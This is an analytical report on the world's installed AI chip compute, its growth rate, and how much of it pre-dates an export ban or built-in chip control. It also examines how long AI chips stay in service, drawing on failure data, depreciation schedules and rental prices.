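# Slower growth in AI compute and the weight of chips already installed

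## How much AI compute is installed, and how fast is it growing?

AI compute is the computing power of the specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. The chips are installed in data centers, which often hold many thousands of them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Google and Amazon design most of the rest. Sales have grown so fast since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 that 2024 and 2025 accounted for more than nine-tenths of the AI compute sold between 2022 and 2025.

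Governments that want a say over who builds powerful AI have looked at regulating chips, and such rules usually apply first to chips that have not shipped yet. The share of compute a rule covers, and how quickly that share grows, depend on how much compute was already installed and how fast new chips are added.

The installed stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in working use at a given date. The flow is the computing power of the chips newly shipped in a given period. Suppose a company starts January with 1,000 chips, 2,000 more of the same kind arrive by December, and none of them break. The flow for the year is 2,000 chips, and the stock at the end of it is 3,000. The original chips now make up a third of the stock. If only 500 new chips had arrived, the original chips would still make up two-thirds.

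### Bans and built-in controls

One kind of chip control is an export ban, which forbids companies from shipping certain chips to certain buyers. Another is a built-in control, a feature in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) that reports or limits where or how someone uses the chip. A government could require every new chip to have a built-in control.

Export rules and controls built into chips both act on new chips. For example, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 as variants of its leading chips that it could legally sell in China, but the United States banned those sales in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China a much weaker chip, the H20, from February 2024 until a new ban in April 2025. These dates come from the research group Epoch AI, whose quarterly estimates add up to about 240,000 A800s and H800s and about 1.5 million H20s. The bans stopped new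 shipments but did not remove the chips already delivered. Similarly, requiring chips made from next January to have a built-in control that reports their location would not, by itself, affect chips made earlier.

For an export ban, the stock that matters is the compute in the banned country, while for a built-in control on all new chips it is the compute in the whole world. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, including chips China makes itself, against 72% for the United States.

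### Counting the world's AI chips

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent. This is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates H100-equivalents from theoretical peak speed. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the quantity of chips. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

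Real performance can differ from that. Running AI agents depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, and Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6x in a year when compute by the usual measure grew 2.6x. For this work, H100-equivalents probably give too little weight to new chips and too much to old ones.

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so any world total is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales from the revenue the company reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. It splits that revenue among chip models, based mostly on what executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts.

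Nvidia's Blackwell sales illustrate the method. In the three months to late January 2025, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. At about $37,000 each, that is roughly 300,000 chips. About two-thirds of those three months fell in 2024, so Epoch AI lists about 201,000 Blackwell chips for the last calendar quarter of 2024. Each has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, for a total of 508,000 H100-equivalents.

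Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and its close relatives) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its estimate for Blackwell, the newest generation, is 15% too low, which is a real error but a small one compared with growth rates of 150% a year or more.

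Other makers' chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates Google's from the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, and a model of what those chips cost to produce. For Amazon, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on a guess that the 1.3 million at two large sites built for the AI developer Anthropic were about half the total. Epoch AI has since been able to use a figure from Amazon itself. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside estimates, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Most of the 90% confidence intervals in the database span a factor of about two.

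Epoch AI's chip count has no data on smaller makers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around the start of 2023 for Google and in 2024 for the other makers it covers. The count also doesn't subtract retired chips. This causes little error while each year's sales are much larger than those of a few years before. The error would be larger if growth slowed, because the total would then depend more on service life, the years between a chip's installation and its retirement.

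### The total, and how much of it is running

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave a figure of about 20 million for the end of 2025. Much of the difference arises because the January data covered Nvidia's sales only to late October.

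In the table, the figures for 2022 to 2024 are sums of the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The flow for 2025 is the amount needed to bring the total to 20 million.

| Year | Flow: sold during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold since the start of 2022 (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 |

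The early rows are somewhat low because they omit some makers and older chips. If buyers add 2.5 times as much compute in 2026 as they did in 2025, in line with the recent trend, they will add about 33 million H100-equivalents during the year and the installed total will pass 50 million.

These figures count chips sold, and fewer are running. A delivered chip still has to go into a server, and the server into a building with power and cooling. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut the time to weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale before the data center's owner receives the chips, because many of them go first to companies that assemble servers. Epoch AI does not know the true delay. If it is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about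 12 million were. So between a fifth and two-fifths of the compute sold since 2022 may not have been switched on by then.

This follows from fast growth, though it is surprising in an industry short of compute. A one-quarter delay leaves out one quarter's sales, and when sales are growing this fast, the latest quarter is a large share of all sales to date. If growth slowed, the same delay would leave out a smaller share.

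The installed stock, strictly speaking, is the chips that are running. The sales total is a better guide to how many chips a control does not cover, because it also counts those that had shipped but were still in warehouses when the control took effect.

### Why the growth estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. At that rate, capacity doubles every seven months. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You put growth since 2024 at about 2.5x a year in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

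The two figures differ mainly because their trend lines start in different years, so the gap between them is not evidence of a slowdown between January and October. Both describe growth in the flow of new computing power. The January estimate refers to total capacity, but it comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the computing power sold each quarter. A line that begins in 2022 includes the boom of 2023, which a line that begins in 2024 leaves out. Epoch AI notes that quarterly additions grew at roughly 6x a year during that boom, driven by the new H100.

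Changes in coverage may widen the gap slightly. The data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024, when they supplied about 25% of the compute sold, according to the January table. Some of the jump from 2023 to 2024 therefore comes from adding these makers to the data. Epoch AI judges the effect on its growth rate to be minimal, which seems fair for a series that grew about fortyfold between the end of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, though the effect does push the 3.3x upward. The 2.5x is unaffected and more recent, so it is the better starting point for thinking about the next few years.

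Epoch AI estimates that the total stock about tripled in 2025, which is faster than the flow has been growing. This can happen after a boom. At the end of 2024 the stock was only 1.3 times that year's flow, so another year of much larger shipments almost tripled it. If the flow keeps growing by 2.5x a year, growth in the stock will settle toward 2.5x too.

Over a longer period, 2023 looks like the exception. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia chips alone had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019.

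Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant, because with only ten or so quarterly figures, a steady 2.5x and a gradual slowing both fit. The quarters in question may also fall in a lull between chip generations. Late in a generation's life, the speed of the typical new chip stops rising, so the flow can grow only as fast as the number of new chips until a better chip arrives and the flow jumps. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

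Google's chips made such a jump in 2026. Venkat Somala and Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter than in its second, and that the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster. The data so far don't settle whether growth has slowed, but a few quarters of Rubin sales should show whether the apparent slowing was a lull.

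### Gigawatts grow more slowly than computing power

Companies and utilities often give the size of AI data centers in gigawatts of electric power. Power is a useful measure, but it doesn't grow at the same rate as computing power. OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year over the same period, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million.

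The difference comes from efficiency. Based on the rated power in Epoch AI's table, one H100-equivalent requires about 1,270 watts of A100s (the generation before the H100), 700 watts of H100s, or about 475 watts of Blackwell B200s. Each new gigawatt therefore supplies more compute than the last one did. The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt depends on which chips a company bought in which year, so no single conversion rate holds for long.

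Epoch AI's January 2026 release put the power draw of all the chips in its data at over 10 gigawatts, counting the chips alone. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives about 30 gigawatts for all chips sold through 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. For this larger figure, it multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. It calculates both figures as if every chip ran at full power, which overstates what the chips draw on an ordinary day.

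Treating a forecast of growth in gigawatts as a forecast of growth in compute would overstate the older chips' share of compute, because newer chips supply more compute per watt. Counting chip power only, one gigawatt of H100s supplies about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and one gigawatt of B200s supplies about 2.1 million. If both were installed, the H100s would account for half of the power but only 40% of the compute.

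## How does the growth rate set the share held by old chips?

Suppose the installed stock is 100 units of computing power today and grows 2.5x a year, and nobody retires any chips. The stock will be 250 units after one year and 625 after two. Today's chips will still supply 100 units, or 40% of the stock after one year and 16% after two. If the stock grew only 1.25x a year, it would reach about 156 units after two years, and today's chips would supply 64% of it.

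### Steady growth without retirement

Call the yearly growth factor G, and ask what share of today's stock is more than *a* years old. The stock *a* years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of G^a, which means G multiplied by itself *a* times. If nobody has retired any chips since then, all the chips in that earlier stock are still running, and they are the only chips now more than *a* years old. So:

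share older than *a* years = 1 / G^a = G^(-a)

The size of the stock does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same for 20 million H100-equivalents as for 200 million.

The table below applies the formula to four growth rates (own calculation). The two higher rates, 3.3x and 2.5x, are Epoch AI's estimates of recent growth, and the two lower rates represent slower growth in the future.

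| Yearly growth | Share older than one year | Older than two years | Older than four years | Time for an old group's share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | 30% | 9% | 1% | 7 months |
| 2.5x | 40% | 16% | 3% | 9 months |
| 1.5x | 67% | 44% | 20% | 21 months |
| 1.25x | 80% | 64% | 41% | 37 months |

The halving time in the last column equals the time the stock takes to double. If compute doubles every nine months, the share held by any fixed group of chips halves every nine months.

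Slower growth has a larger proportional effect on the share held by older chips. At 1.5x a year, chips older than two years hold a little under three times the share they would hold at 2.5x. For chips older than four years, the ratio is nearly eight.

Epoch AI starts its chip count in 2022 partly because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. With growth of 2.5x a year, those shipments would be 84% of the stock. With growth of 1.25x, they would be only 36%, and a count that covered just a few recent years would miss much of the world's compute.

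Epoch AI used the same formula in an older estimate of Nvidia's chips, which could have counted chips sold second-hand twice. Compute was growing 2.3x a year, so Epoch AI reasoned that if owners keep their chips for three years before selling them, second-hand chips are probably less than 1/2.3^3 of the total, or about 8%. At 1.5x a year, that limit would be 30%.

### How retirement limits the share

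Chips eventually go out of service, the oldest first. The simplest way to model this is to give every chip the same service life of L years.

Start with every chip ever shipped, and call their combined computing power 1. By the formula above, chips older than L years account for G^(-L) of that. Their owners have retired them, so the working stock is 1 − G^(-L). Chips that are more than *a* years old but have not yet reached L account for G^(-a) − G^(-L). Dividing one by the other gives:

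share older than *a* years = (G^(-a) − G^(-L)) / (1 − G^(-L))

Retiring chips after six years barely changes the share held by old chips at the recent growth rate of 2.5x a year. Chips older than two years still make up about 16% of the total, because few chips are old enough to retire. At 1.5x, retirement lowers the share older than two years from 44% to 39% and the share older than four years from 20% to 12%. At 1.25x, it lowers the two-year share from 64% to 51% and the four-year share from 41% to 20%.

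Retirement also puts a ceiling on the old share. If companies ship the same amount of compute every year and each chip lasts six years, the working stock consists of six equal yearly batches. Four of the six are more than two years old, so chips older than two years hold 67% of the stock. In general, the ceiling is (L − *a*)/L, where L is the chip lifetime and *a* is the age above which a chip counts as old. The old share can exceed this ceiling only if shipments fall from one year to the next, and it would eventually reach 100% if shipments stopped entirely.

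The assumed service life therefore matters much more when growth is slow. In its Nvidia estimate, Epoch AI assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It also tried averages of three and nine years. Estimated growth was 2.3x a year in both cases, and the estimated total was about 3 million H100-equivalents with the three-year average and 4 million with the nine-year average. With steady growth of 1.25x a year, 51% of all the compute ever shipped would be out of service if every chip lasted exactly three years, but only 13% if every chip lasted exactly nine. How long chips actually last is disputed.

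### When growth slows after a control

The formulas so far assume that growth has always run at the same rate. A slowdown after a control needs a different calculation. Pre-control chips are those shipped before a given export ban or built-in control took effect, and their share at any later date is:

pre-control share = surviving pre-control compute / (surviving pre-control compute + surviving compute added since)

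The growth rate on the day of measurement does not appear here. What counts is everything added since the control.

If a stock of chips has long grown 2.5x a year and stands at 100 units when a control takes effect, it stood at 40 units a year earlier, so companies added 60 units in the year before the control. The next table shows what happens if shipments then grow at different rates, still assuming no chips are retired (own calculation). At 1.5x, for example, companies add 90 units in the first year and 135 in the second.

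| Yearly growth in shipments after the control | Pre-control share after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (no slowdown) | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 1.5x | 53% | 31% | 12% |
| 1.25x | 57% | 37% | 19% |
| 1x (shipments stay flat) | 63% | 45% | 29% |

Every slowdown raises the share held by old chips, but by less than the steady-growth table would suggest. After two years of shipments growing 1.25x a year, pre-control chips hold 37% of the stock, where the steady-growth formula gives 64%. The gap arises because shipments are already large when the slowdown begins. Each year's shipments make up three-fifths of the year-end stock if the stock has been growing 2.5x a year, compared with a fifth if it has always grown 1.25x. Even if shipments grow only slowly from then on, they quickly outweigh the chips already in place.

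For the same reason, growth in the stock takes several years to settle at the new rate. If growth in shipments slows to 1.5x a year, the stock still grows 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the second. A forecast that compute growth will fall to 1.5x therefore means something quite different if it refers to shipments rather than the stock.

The share held by old chips also depends on when the slowdown starts. Suppose shipments grow 2.5x for one more year after the control, to 150 units, and then stay flat. Two years after the control, the stock is 400 units and pre-control chips hold 25% of it. If shipments had gone flat on the day of the control, the old chips would have held 45%. Shipments don't grow in the second year in either case, so the difference comes from the extra year of fast growth, which raised shipments in both years.

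### The bulge of young chips

When the stock of AI compute grows fast, new chips make up most of it. If the stock grows by a factor of G each year and no chips are retired, chips less than a year old make up 1 − 1/G of the total, which is 60% at 2.5x and 20% at 1.25x. Epoch AI's world totals fit this pattern, with 2025 accounting for about 65% of the compute sold since the start of 2022.

A pre-control stock lasts longer when more of its computing power is in young chips. In a stock that has grown 2.5x a year, 60 of every 100 units of computing power are in chips less than a year old, 24 are in chips between one and two years old, and about 10 are in chips between two and three. If every chip runs for six years, the youngest 60 units are all still running five years later. A stock that had grown 1.25x a year would have about 27% of its computing power left by then.

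The next table shows the 100 units over six years, assuming that chips last six years and shipments stay flat at 60 units a year (own calculation).

| Years after the control | Pre-control compute still running | Compute added since | Whole stock | Pre-control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 99 | 60 | 159 | 62% |
| 2 | 97 | 120 | 217 | 45% |
| 3 | 94 | 180 | 274 | 34% |
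| 4 | 84 | 240 | 324 | 26% |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 360 | 17% |
| 6 | 0 | 360 | 360 | 0% |

Shipments stay flat in this example, yet the stock grows 59% in the first year and levels off at 3.6 times its starting size, when owners retire as much compute each year as they install. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI similarly notes that the stock can grow for years even if capital spending is flat.

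Flat spending would reduce the old chips' share more than flat shipments would, because chips deliver more computing power per dollar over time. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year. At that rate, a constant budget buys 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, and two years after the control the old chips would hold about 36% of the stock, compared with 45% under flat shipments.

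When growth has been this fast, a forecast of flat shipments also needs to specify the level. The example holds shipments at the last full year's total of 60 units, but by the end of that year companies were shipping at a rate of about 92 units a year. If shipments stayed at that rate, the pre-control share after two years would be about 35%.

The sudden drop to zero in the sixth year comes from assuming that every chip lasts equally long. In practice some chips fail early and others run longer, so the decline would be more gradual. The large group of chips installed just before the control would still retire around the same time, and replacing them would take a full year's shipments at the flat rate.

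The installed stock is much older when a control arrives late in a slowdown. If the control in this example came four years after shipments went flat, pre-control chips would make up 240 of the 360 units two years later, or 67%, which is the ceiling for six-year lives. If it came at the start of the flat period, they would make up 45% after two years.

### A check against Nvidia's chips

The formula can be compared with real data from Nvidia's history. Epoch AI has estimated the installed computing power of Nvidia's data center chips by generation, including Volta, Ampere and Hopper. It divided Nvidia's revenue among the generations using a database of known AI data centers, then subtracted chips expected to have failed. The table gives its estimates for the last quarter of each year, with totals converted to H100-equivalents.

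| Last quarter of | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Total (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | 0% | 0.14 |
| 2021 | 33% | 66% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | 0% | 0.85 |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% | 3.9 |

Ampere's share fell from 87% to 21% in two years, although its computing power rose by about a tenth, from 0.74 million H100-equivalents to 0.82 million. Nearly all of the fall occurred because about 3 million H100-equivalents of Hopper chips were added. Volta's share fell further, from 96% to 12% between late 2019 and late 2022, although its computing power roughly doubled.

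The steady-growth formula comes close to these results. At 2.3x a year, the trend Epoch AI found for this series, chips older than two years should make up 19% of the stock. If all the chips installed by late 2022 had survived, they would have made up 22% of the stock in late 2024. Ampere and older generations made up 23%, slightly more because buyers kept installing Ampere chips in 2023. For chips older than four years, the formula gives 3.6%, and the chips installed by late 2020 would have made up 3.5% of the late 2024 stock if they had all survived.

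This is a modest test, because the 2.3x comes from the same series. The agreement means growth was steady enough for a simple formula to work, even though yearly growth ranged from about 1.7x in 2023 to 2.7x in 2024.

Epoch AI also draws a rule of thumb from this series: older generations tend to fall below half of total compute about four years after their introduction. This is consistent with a formula that leaves four-year-old chips only 3% or 4% of the stock, because a generation stays on sale for years and many of its chips are much newer than its launch date suggests. Nvidia, for example, first shipped Ampere chips in 2020 and was still selling them in 2023.

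The division among generations is the weakest part of the series. It comes from a database that covers only about 20% of Nvidia's sales, and Epoch AI assumes that the rest had the same mix. Epoch AI's newer chip count includes about 0.32 million H100-equivalents of Ampere sales since the start of 2022, while the older series adds at least half a million over roughly the same period, even after subtracting failures. Ampere's 21% share in late 2024 may therefore be too high. The two sources are much closer on Hopper once the older series' three-month delay between sale and installation is removed.

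The newer count extends the comparison to the next change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell. The figures below are sums of the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. They are not a continuation of the table above, because the newer count starts in 2022 and ignores retirements.

At the end of 2024, Hopper chips made up 82% of the Nvidia compute sold since 2022, and Blackwell chips made up 11%. By late October 2025, Hopper's share had halved to 41% and Blackwell's had risen to 56%. Hopper's share fell even though Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips, and their total computing power rose from 3.9 million to 4.6 million H100-equivalents over those ten months.

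Two other sources suggest that this estimate, if anything, understates the change. Nvidia's own shipment figures, which exclude China, include more Blackwells than Epoch AI estimated. They put Hopper at about 35% of the two generations' combined compute in October 2025, compared with about 40% in Epoch AI's estimates for the same group of chips. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, separately estimates that Hopper would hold slightly over a third at the end of the year. Epoch AI's count would have reached about 37% by then if Nvidia's sales had continued at their October pace.

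These shares measure computing power. Older chips make up a larger share of the chip count, because the number of chips grows more slowly than their computing power. By late October 2025, the Nvidia chips sold from 2022 through 2024 made up 41% of the computing power sold since 2022, but 62% of the chips. The formula works for either measure, as long as G is that measure's growth factor.

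## How long do AI chips stay in use?

An AI chip's life can end in three ways. The chip can break. Its owner can finish writing off its cost, which ends its life in the company's accounts but doesn't affect the chip itself. Or the owner can switch it off because running it is no longer profitable, which is called economic retirement.

A chip leaves the installed stock only when it fails or when its owner retires it because it is no longer worth running. Most of the public argument has been about the chip lifetimes companies assume in their accounts, because companies publish those figures and they affect profits. A chip that its first owner sells or moves to less demanding work stays in the stock, so the first owner's plans can be a poor guide to how long it runs.

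### Physical failure

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research supercomputer that uses Nvidia's A40, A100 and H100 AI chips, which are GPUs (graphics processing units). The chips' memory ran more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of their hardware. The least reliable part was a small built-in processor that helps manage the chip. Errors in the links between chips often did no harm, because the hardware detected them and sent the data again.

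An error can interrupt a job without destroying the chip, so these figures don't give a yearly rate of permanent failure. The researchers estimated that a larger system would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover failures. Even at 20%, five-sixths of the chips would be doing useful work at any time. New chips need spares too, so the need for spares has little effect on old chips' share of the total.

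The A100's history suggests that many chips can last at least five or six years. Nvidia first shipped it in June 2020 and was winding down sales by September 2023, so most A100s are now between 3 and 6.5 years old. Customers still rent large numbers of them. Google's chips may last even longer. According to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), the research firm Alpine Macro wrote in December 2025 that Google was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Neither example shows how many chips of the same age had already failed.

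### Depreciation schedules

Depreciation spreads the cost of a purchase over the years a company expects to use it. If a company buys $1 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, it records an expense of $200 million a year. If it expects them to last six years, the expense falls to about $167 million a year and yearly profit rises, although the company has spent the same amount.

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the depreciation periods from companies' latest annual reports. None of the companies lists AI chips separately, so the figures also cover ordinary servers.

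| Company | Assumed life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment | From 5 to 6 years in 2024; some equipment back to 5 in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Generally 6 years | None stated |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | From 5 to 6 years in 2023 |

These depreciation periods used to be three or four years. In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called the longer periods "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Obsolescence* (Babbage, 2025) cites an Economist article in which skeptics of the longer periods thought two to three years was more realistic.

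Critics also point to Amazon and Meta, which both changed their depreciation periods on January 1, 2025. Amazon shortened the period for some equipment, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change reduced its 2025 profit by $1.0 billion. Meta lengthened its periods, which raised its 2025 profit by $2.59 billion.

Cooper replied in *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) that this difference doesn't show that either company is wrong. Under accounting rules, the useful life of equipment depends on how long the company itself plans to use it, and two companies can have different plans for the same chip. A company that plans to sell a chip after three years should also subtract the expected sale price from the chip's cost, which brings its yearly expense closer to that of a company that keeps the chip for six. A company that assumes too long a life eventually has to record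 a loss. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

Burry's charge of fraud goes further than this evidence supports, but depreciation schedules are still weak evidence of how long chips stay in use, because assuming longer lives raises a company's reported profits for at least a few years. Amazon's decision to shorten its schedule is more informative because it lowered the company's reported profits, and Amazon still chose five years, not three.

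### When it pays to retire a chip

If a data center has power and space to spare, its owner should keep an old chip running as long as an hour of its output is worth more than the electricity and upkeep for that hour. The chip's original price doesn't matter, because the owner has already spent the money.

Rents would have to fall a long way before switching off a working A100 saved money. Massed Compute, a company that rents out chips, listed the A100 at $1.38 an hour in October 2026, according to *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia rates the chip at 400 watts, and Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 for servers, cooling and the rest of the building brings that to about 1 kilowatt. If electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running the chip uses 8 cents of electricity an hour, which leaves $1.30 for repairs, staff, unrented hours and profit. For an H100, at 700 watts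 and $2.73 an hour, $2.59 is left after 14 cents of electricity.

The rule is stricter where power is scarce, because an old chip then takes up power that a newer one could use. The old chip has to earn more per watt than a newer chip would earn after paying for itself. The owner should replace it if:

(R_new − U_new − K) / W_new > (R_old − U_old) / W_old

Here R is a chip's hourly rent, U is its hourly upkeep, W is its power in watts, and K is the new chip's purchase price divided by the number of hours it will run. Electricity cancels out because the data center uses all its available power either way.

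Suppose the newer chip is a B200. A server costs roughly $45,000 per B200, based on estimates Epoch AI collected. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.03 an hour. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis put the B200's rent at $6.62 an hour in early December 2026.

Short-term rents can mislead, though, because a new chip takes years to pay for itself. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by Ornn, a company that tracks rental prices, estimated that customers on a five-year contract pay 80% of the one-month hourly rate for an A100, 60% for an H100 and 54% for a B200. These are analysts' estimates, not actual offers. The last row of the table applies these percentages to the rents above (own calculation, leaving out upkeep).

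| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | about 1,200 W |
| Hourly rent, late 2026 | $1.38 | $2.73 | $6.62 |
| Purchase cost per hour | already paid | already paid | $1.03 |
| Hourly earnings per kilowatt of chip power, at current rents | $3.45 | $3.90 | $4.66 |
| Same, at five-year contract rents | $2.77 | $2.33 | $2.11 |

An owner short of power should replace both older chips at current rents but keep both at five-year rents. The result also depends on the B200's rent. Ornn put it at $8.92 an hour in early December, well above SemiAnalysis's figure. Using Ornn's figure, the B200 earns $3.14 per kilowatt even at five-year rents, more than either older chip. Upkeep would slightly favor the B200, because a kilowatt runs three times as many A100s as B200s.

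*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found an even wider gap between short and long contracts for whole data centers. New data centers earned about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building them cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year, spread over five years. Owners therefore have much more reason to replace old chips quickly if they expect today's short-term rents to last than if they have to sign five-year contracts.

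### Rental and resale prices

Rents for older chips fell for a long time and then rose. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour at its peak. By December 17, 2025, the price tracker Silicon Data put the rent at $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100.

By then, prices for longer contracts had already begun to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some renewals run through 2028. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise to demand for AI agents and open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). More expensive memory also raised the price of new servers, which led some operators to delay installing them.

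In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. It thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause, because both were buying compute faster than the industry was adding it.

Demand for the A100 kept rising over the summer. Between March and September, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, according to Ornn, even though cloud companies listed 13% more of them. The A100's short-term rent rose 20%. Some of the newly listed chips may have come from owners who no longer wanted them for their own work, but new users rented them.

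Between May and November, the B200's short-term rent rose 28% and its rent on two-year contracts rose 14%, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rents for the older H100 and A100 rose much less. This widening gap strengthens the case for replacing old chips where power is scarce, though it doesn't make old chips unprofitable elsewhere.

Demand for AI chips showed signs of weakness in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, cut its rents for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, and that Anthropic returned some chips. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some startups had rented more than they could use.

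The main price indexes had not fallen much by early December. Ornn saw a small, one-time dip in short-term rents after the United States restricted Chinese users' remote access to advanced chips. According to Сизов, one cloud executive estimated that the restriction might return about 1 gigawatt of compute to the market, but thought this was too little to cause a glut.

Renting an A100 at October's list prices cost about the same as in December 2025, and renting an H100 cost about 30% more. The comparison is rough because one set of prices comes from an index and the other from a single company. Still, if a chip's rent holds steady as it ages, its owner has no immediate economic reason to retire it.

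It is less clear how long customers can keep paying these rents. Phillips (2026) noted in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell sharply during 2026 while rents rose. If AI companies keep earning less for each token, they may eventually refuse to pay as much to rent chips.

There is less evidence on resale prices. Smugglers' prices in China for Nvidia chips covered by US export restrictions more than doubled between January and June 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. That increase reflects the restrictions as well as general demand, so it is weak evidence of what a used H100 would sell for in Texas. It does suggest that owners in China have good reason to keep their chips.

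### The case for short lives

In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, written in December 2025, Mihir Kshirsagar disputed Nvidia's argument that less demanding users keep old chips in use. He doubted there were enough of these buyers, because Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center equipment a year and the businesses that might buy it used were a much smaller market. Most companies rent AI services and have no data center to put a used chip in, and many of those that do have one are trying to sell old chips themselves.

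Nvidia releases better chips every 12 to 18 months. Kshirsagar compared the effect on older chips to Tesla's price cuts, which sharply reduced the value of used Teslas because buyers could get a new one for a similar price. He added that where power is limited, an old chip could become worthless once new ones produced sufficiently more output per watt.

His evidence was that rents had fallen, by his account, to little more than the cost of running the chips, so owners were charging almost nothing for the hardware itself. The electricity figures above make this doubtful. At $2.10 an hour, an H100 earned about 15 times the cost of its electricity, so other running costs would have to be very large to account for the rest. H100 rents then rose in 2026, although his argument implied they would keep falling.

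Kshirsagar also cited an index on which Blackwell chips were about 25 times as efficient as older ones. At rated speed, a B200 provides only about 1.5 times the computing power per watt of an H100. The advantage can be much larger for big models that run across many linked chips. An old chip can therefore become obsolete for one kind of work years before another.

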